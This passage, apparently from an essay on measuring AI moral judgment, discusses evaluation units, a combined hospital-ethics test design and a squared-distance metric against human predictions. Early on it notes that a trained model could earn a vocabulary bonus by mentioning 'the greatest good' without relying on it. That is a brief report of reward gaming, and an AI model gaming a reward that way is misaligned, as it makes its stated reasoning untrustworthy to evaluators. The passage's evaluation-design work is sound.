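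An and Du trained each copy of the model on 119 dilemmas about which the theories disagreed and tested it on 50 others. They scored the model's leaning toward each theory, with the three scores summing to 1. The utilitarian score rose from 0.21 to 0.96 and the deontological score from 0.21 to 0.66. The virtue score never rose above its starting point of 0.59. An and Du suggest this was because the model already leaned toward virtue ethics, but a score of 0.59 could still have risen considerably.

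The gains are evidence that a model can apply a whole theory to new dilemmas, although the reported scores are inflated because each is the best that a copy reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training. The target was Claude's opinion of what each theory requires, and An and Du did not test whether the reasoning led to the choice. The bonus for vocabulary was too small to make choosing the wrong action worthwhile, but a model could earn it by mentioning "the greatest good" in an argument that did not depend on it.

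The best way to check a stated reason, whether it comes from a person or a model, is to change the fact it refers to and see whether the verdict changes. This requires no theory of the mind. For example, if a committee member says that the patient's understanding was decisive, the designers can describe the same patient as confused about the danger. If the verdict stays the same, either understanding wasn't decisive or something else in the case was enough to produce the verdict without it.

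Designers also need a way to record reasons without turning them back into principles. Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed "values cards", which record what a person attends to when choosing well. A card from a member of the hospital committee might mention whether the patient can explain the danger in his own words and whether he has had a chance to talk to the doctor alone. These details are easier to look for in a new case than "autonomy", and a designer can vary them one at a time.

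### What each unit offers

Researchers have measured agreement much more thoroughly for some units than for others. In the table, "cost" mainly means the expert time needed to prepare items, since grading has become cheap. *MoReBench* compared automatic graders on about 7,200 decisions, and the selected grader processed all of them for $1.91.

| Unit | Agreement between raters | Coverage | Cost | What a high score would justify saying |
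|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Modest: pairs of physicians gave the same tag 59% of the time | Almost any moral choice | Low | The model predicts the options that the designers gave this label |
| Specified norm | Probably high for facts such as a card's date, lower for competence, but largely untested | One type of decision | Moderate | The model predicts how these people apply these conditions |
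| Rule | High in plain cases, divided when wording and purpose conflict | One type of act in many settings | Low, or moderate with examples | The model recognizes this type of act, including the exceptions tested |
| Case | High near a paradigm case, low between two | Cases close to settled ones | High, since people must judge each one | The model extends these verdicts much as people do |
| Reason | Good on whether a text meets a written criterion (0.75 in *MoReBench*), unknown on which reasons to list | Wherever the fact and its conditions recur | Highest | The model responds to the facts that people relied on |

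Principles cover more situations than the narrower units do, but they justify the weakest and least useful claims. For example, someone deciding whether to let an assistant handle refusals of treatment would learn more from sixteen test items about one relevant norm than from a thousand about autonomy.

### A combined design

A single test could combine these units. Its designer could collect choices using cases, interpret those choices using reasons, label them using norms, and set the target using human predictions.

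First, members of several hospital ethics committees would each decide a set of cases about specific patients, working alone before any discussion, and say which facts they had considered. The designers would then change one of the facts a member mentioned and ask that member to decide again. They would leave out of the labels any reason that made no difference to anyone's decision.

A few cases on which nearly everyone should agree would serve as anchors, such as the conscious patient who refuses blood and the accident victim without documents. If the committee members disagree about an anchor, its description needs rewriting before anyone tests a model on it. A model's answers to harder questions are not worth interpreting if it gets the anchors wrong. Each remaining case would differ from an anchor in one or two known respects, so the test would not need a general measure of similarity.

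The designers would next write norms that fit the decisions and the reasons that survived. For example, they might keep the norm about refusals from the first table and add that the patient must be free of threats. Raters who had not seen the decisions would check which patients meet each condition, and the designers would rewrite any condition the raters could not apply consistently. "Autonomy" could remain as a heading for finding related norms, but it would not be used in scoring.

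To set the target, a new group of people would do the same task as the model. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not ask their crowdworkers to do this. The new group would read a member's earlier decisions, without the norms or the stated reasons, and predict that member's decision about each new patient. The members would decide the new cases too, so the designers could see how often the human predictions were right.

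Since people will often disagree, the target should be the share of them who make each prediction. Let hᵢ be the share of people who expect the member to respect the refusal in item i, and mᵢ the probability that the model gives to the same outcome. Over K items, the model's average squared distance from people is:

D = (1/K) · Σ (mᵢ − hᵢ)²

Suppose 90% of people expect the member to honor the card signed last month, and 35% expect the same for the ten-year-old card. A model that puts the probabilities at 80% and 45% has a distance of 0.01. A model that has learned "always choose autonomy" and puts both at 100% has a distance of about 0.22. The designers can judge whether 0.01 is small by dividing the people into two random groups and measuring the distance between them.

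A designer could still pair values with surface features such as formal language, as the Deep Value Benchmark does. The human predictions would then be a fair standard for judging the model.

People can all make the same mistake, so the human predictions should not count as correct when they conflict with what the members decided. If most people expect a member to transfuse the patient whose card is from last month, and she respects the refusal, a model that predicted her decision is more accurate than they are, even though it scores worse on D. The designers should report both the model's accuracy on real decisions and its distance from the human predictions.

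The test would be expensive because it would need committee members to decide cases, raters to check conditions and a third group to make predictions, all for one type of medical decision. For comparison, *MoReBench* needed 53 experts to write criteria. Language models could save time by drafting the variations and checking them for unintended differences. They should not supply the reasons or the target, because the test would then measure how well one model predicts another.

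Even a careful version would leave some items without a clear answer. The committee that spent two years on pregnant patients who refuse blood would probably have split on such a case, and people predicting its members' decisions might have split too. A model that put the probability near one half would then score well. A single principle label would have forced the designers to mark one of the two answers wrong.
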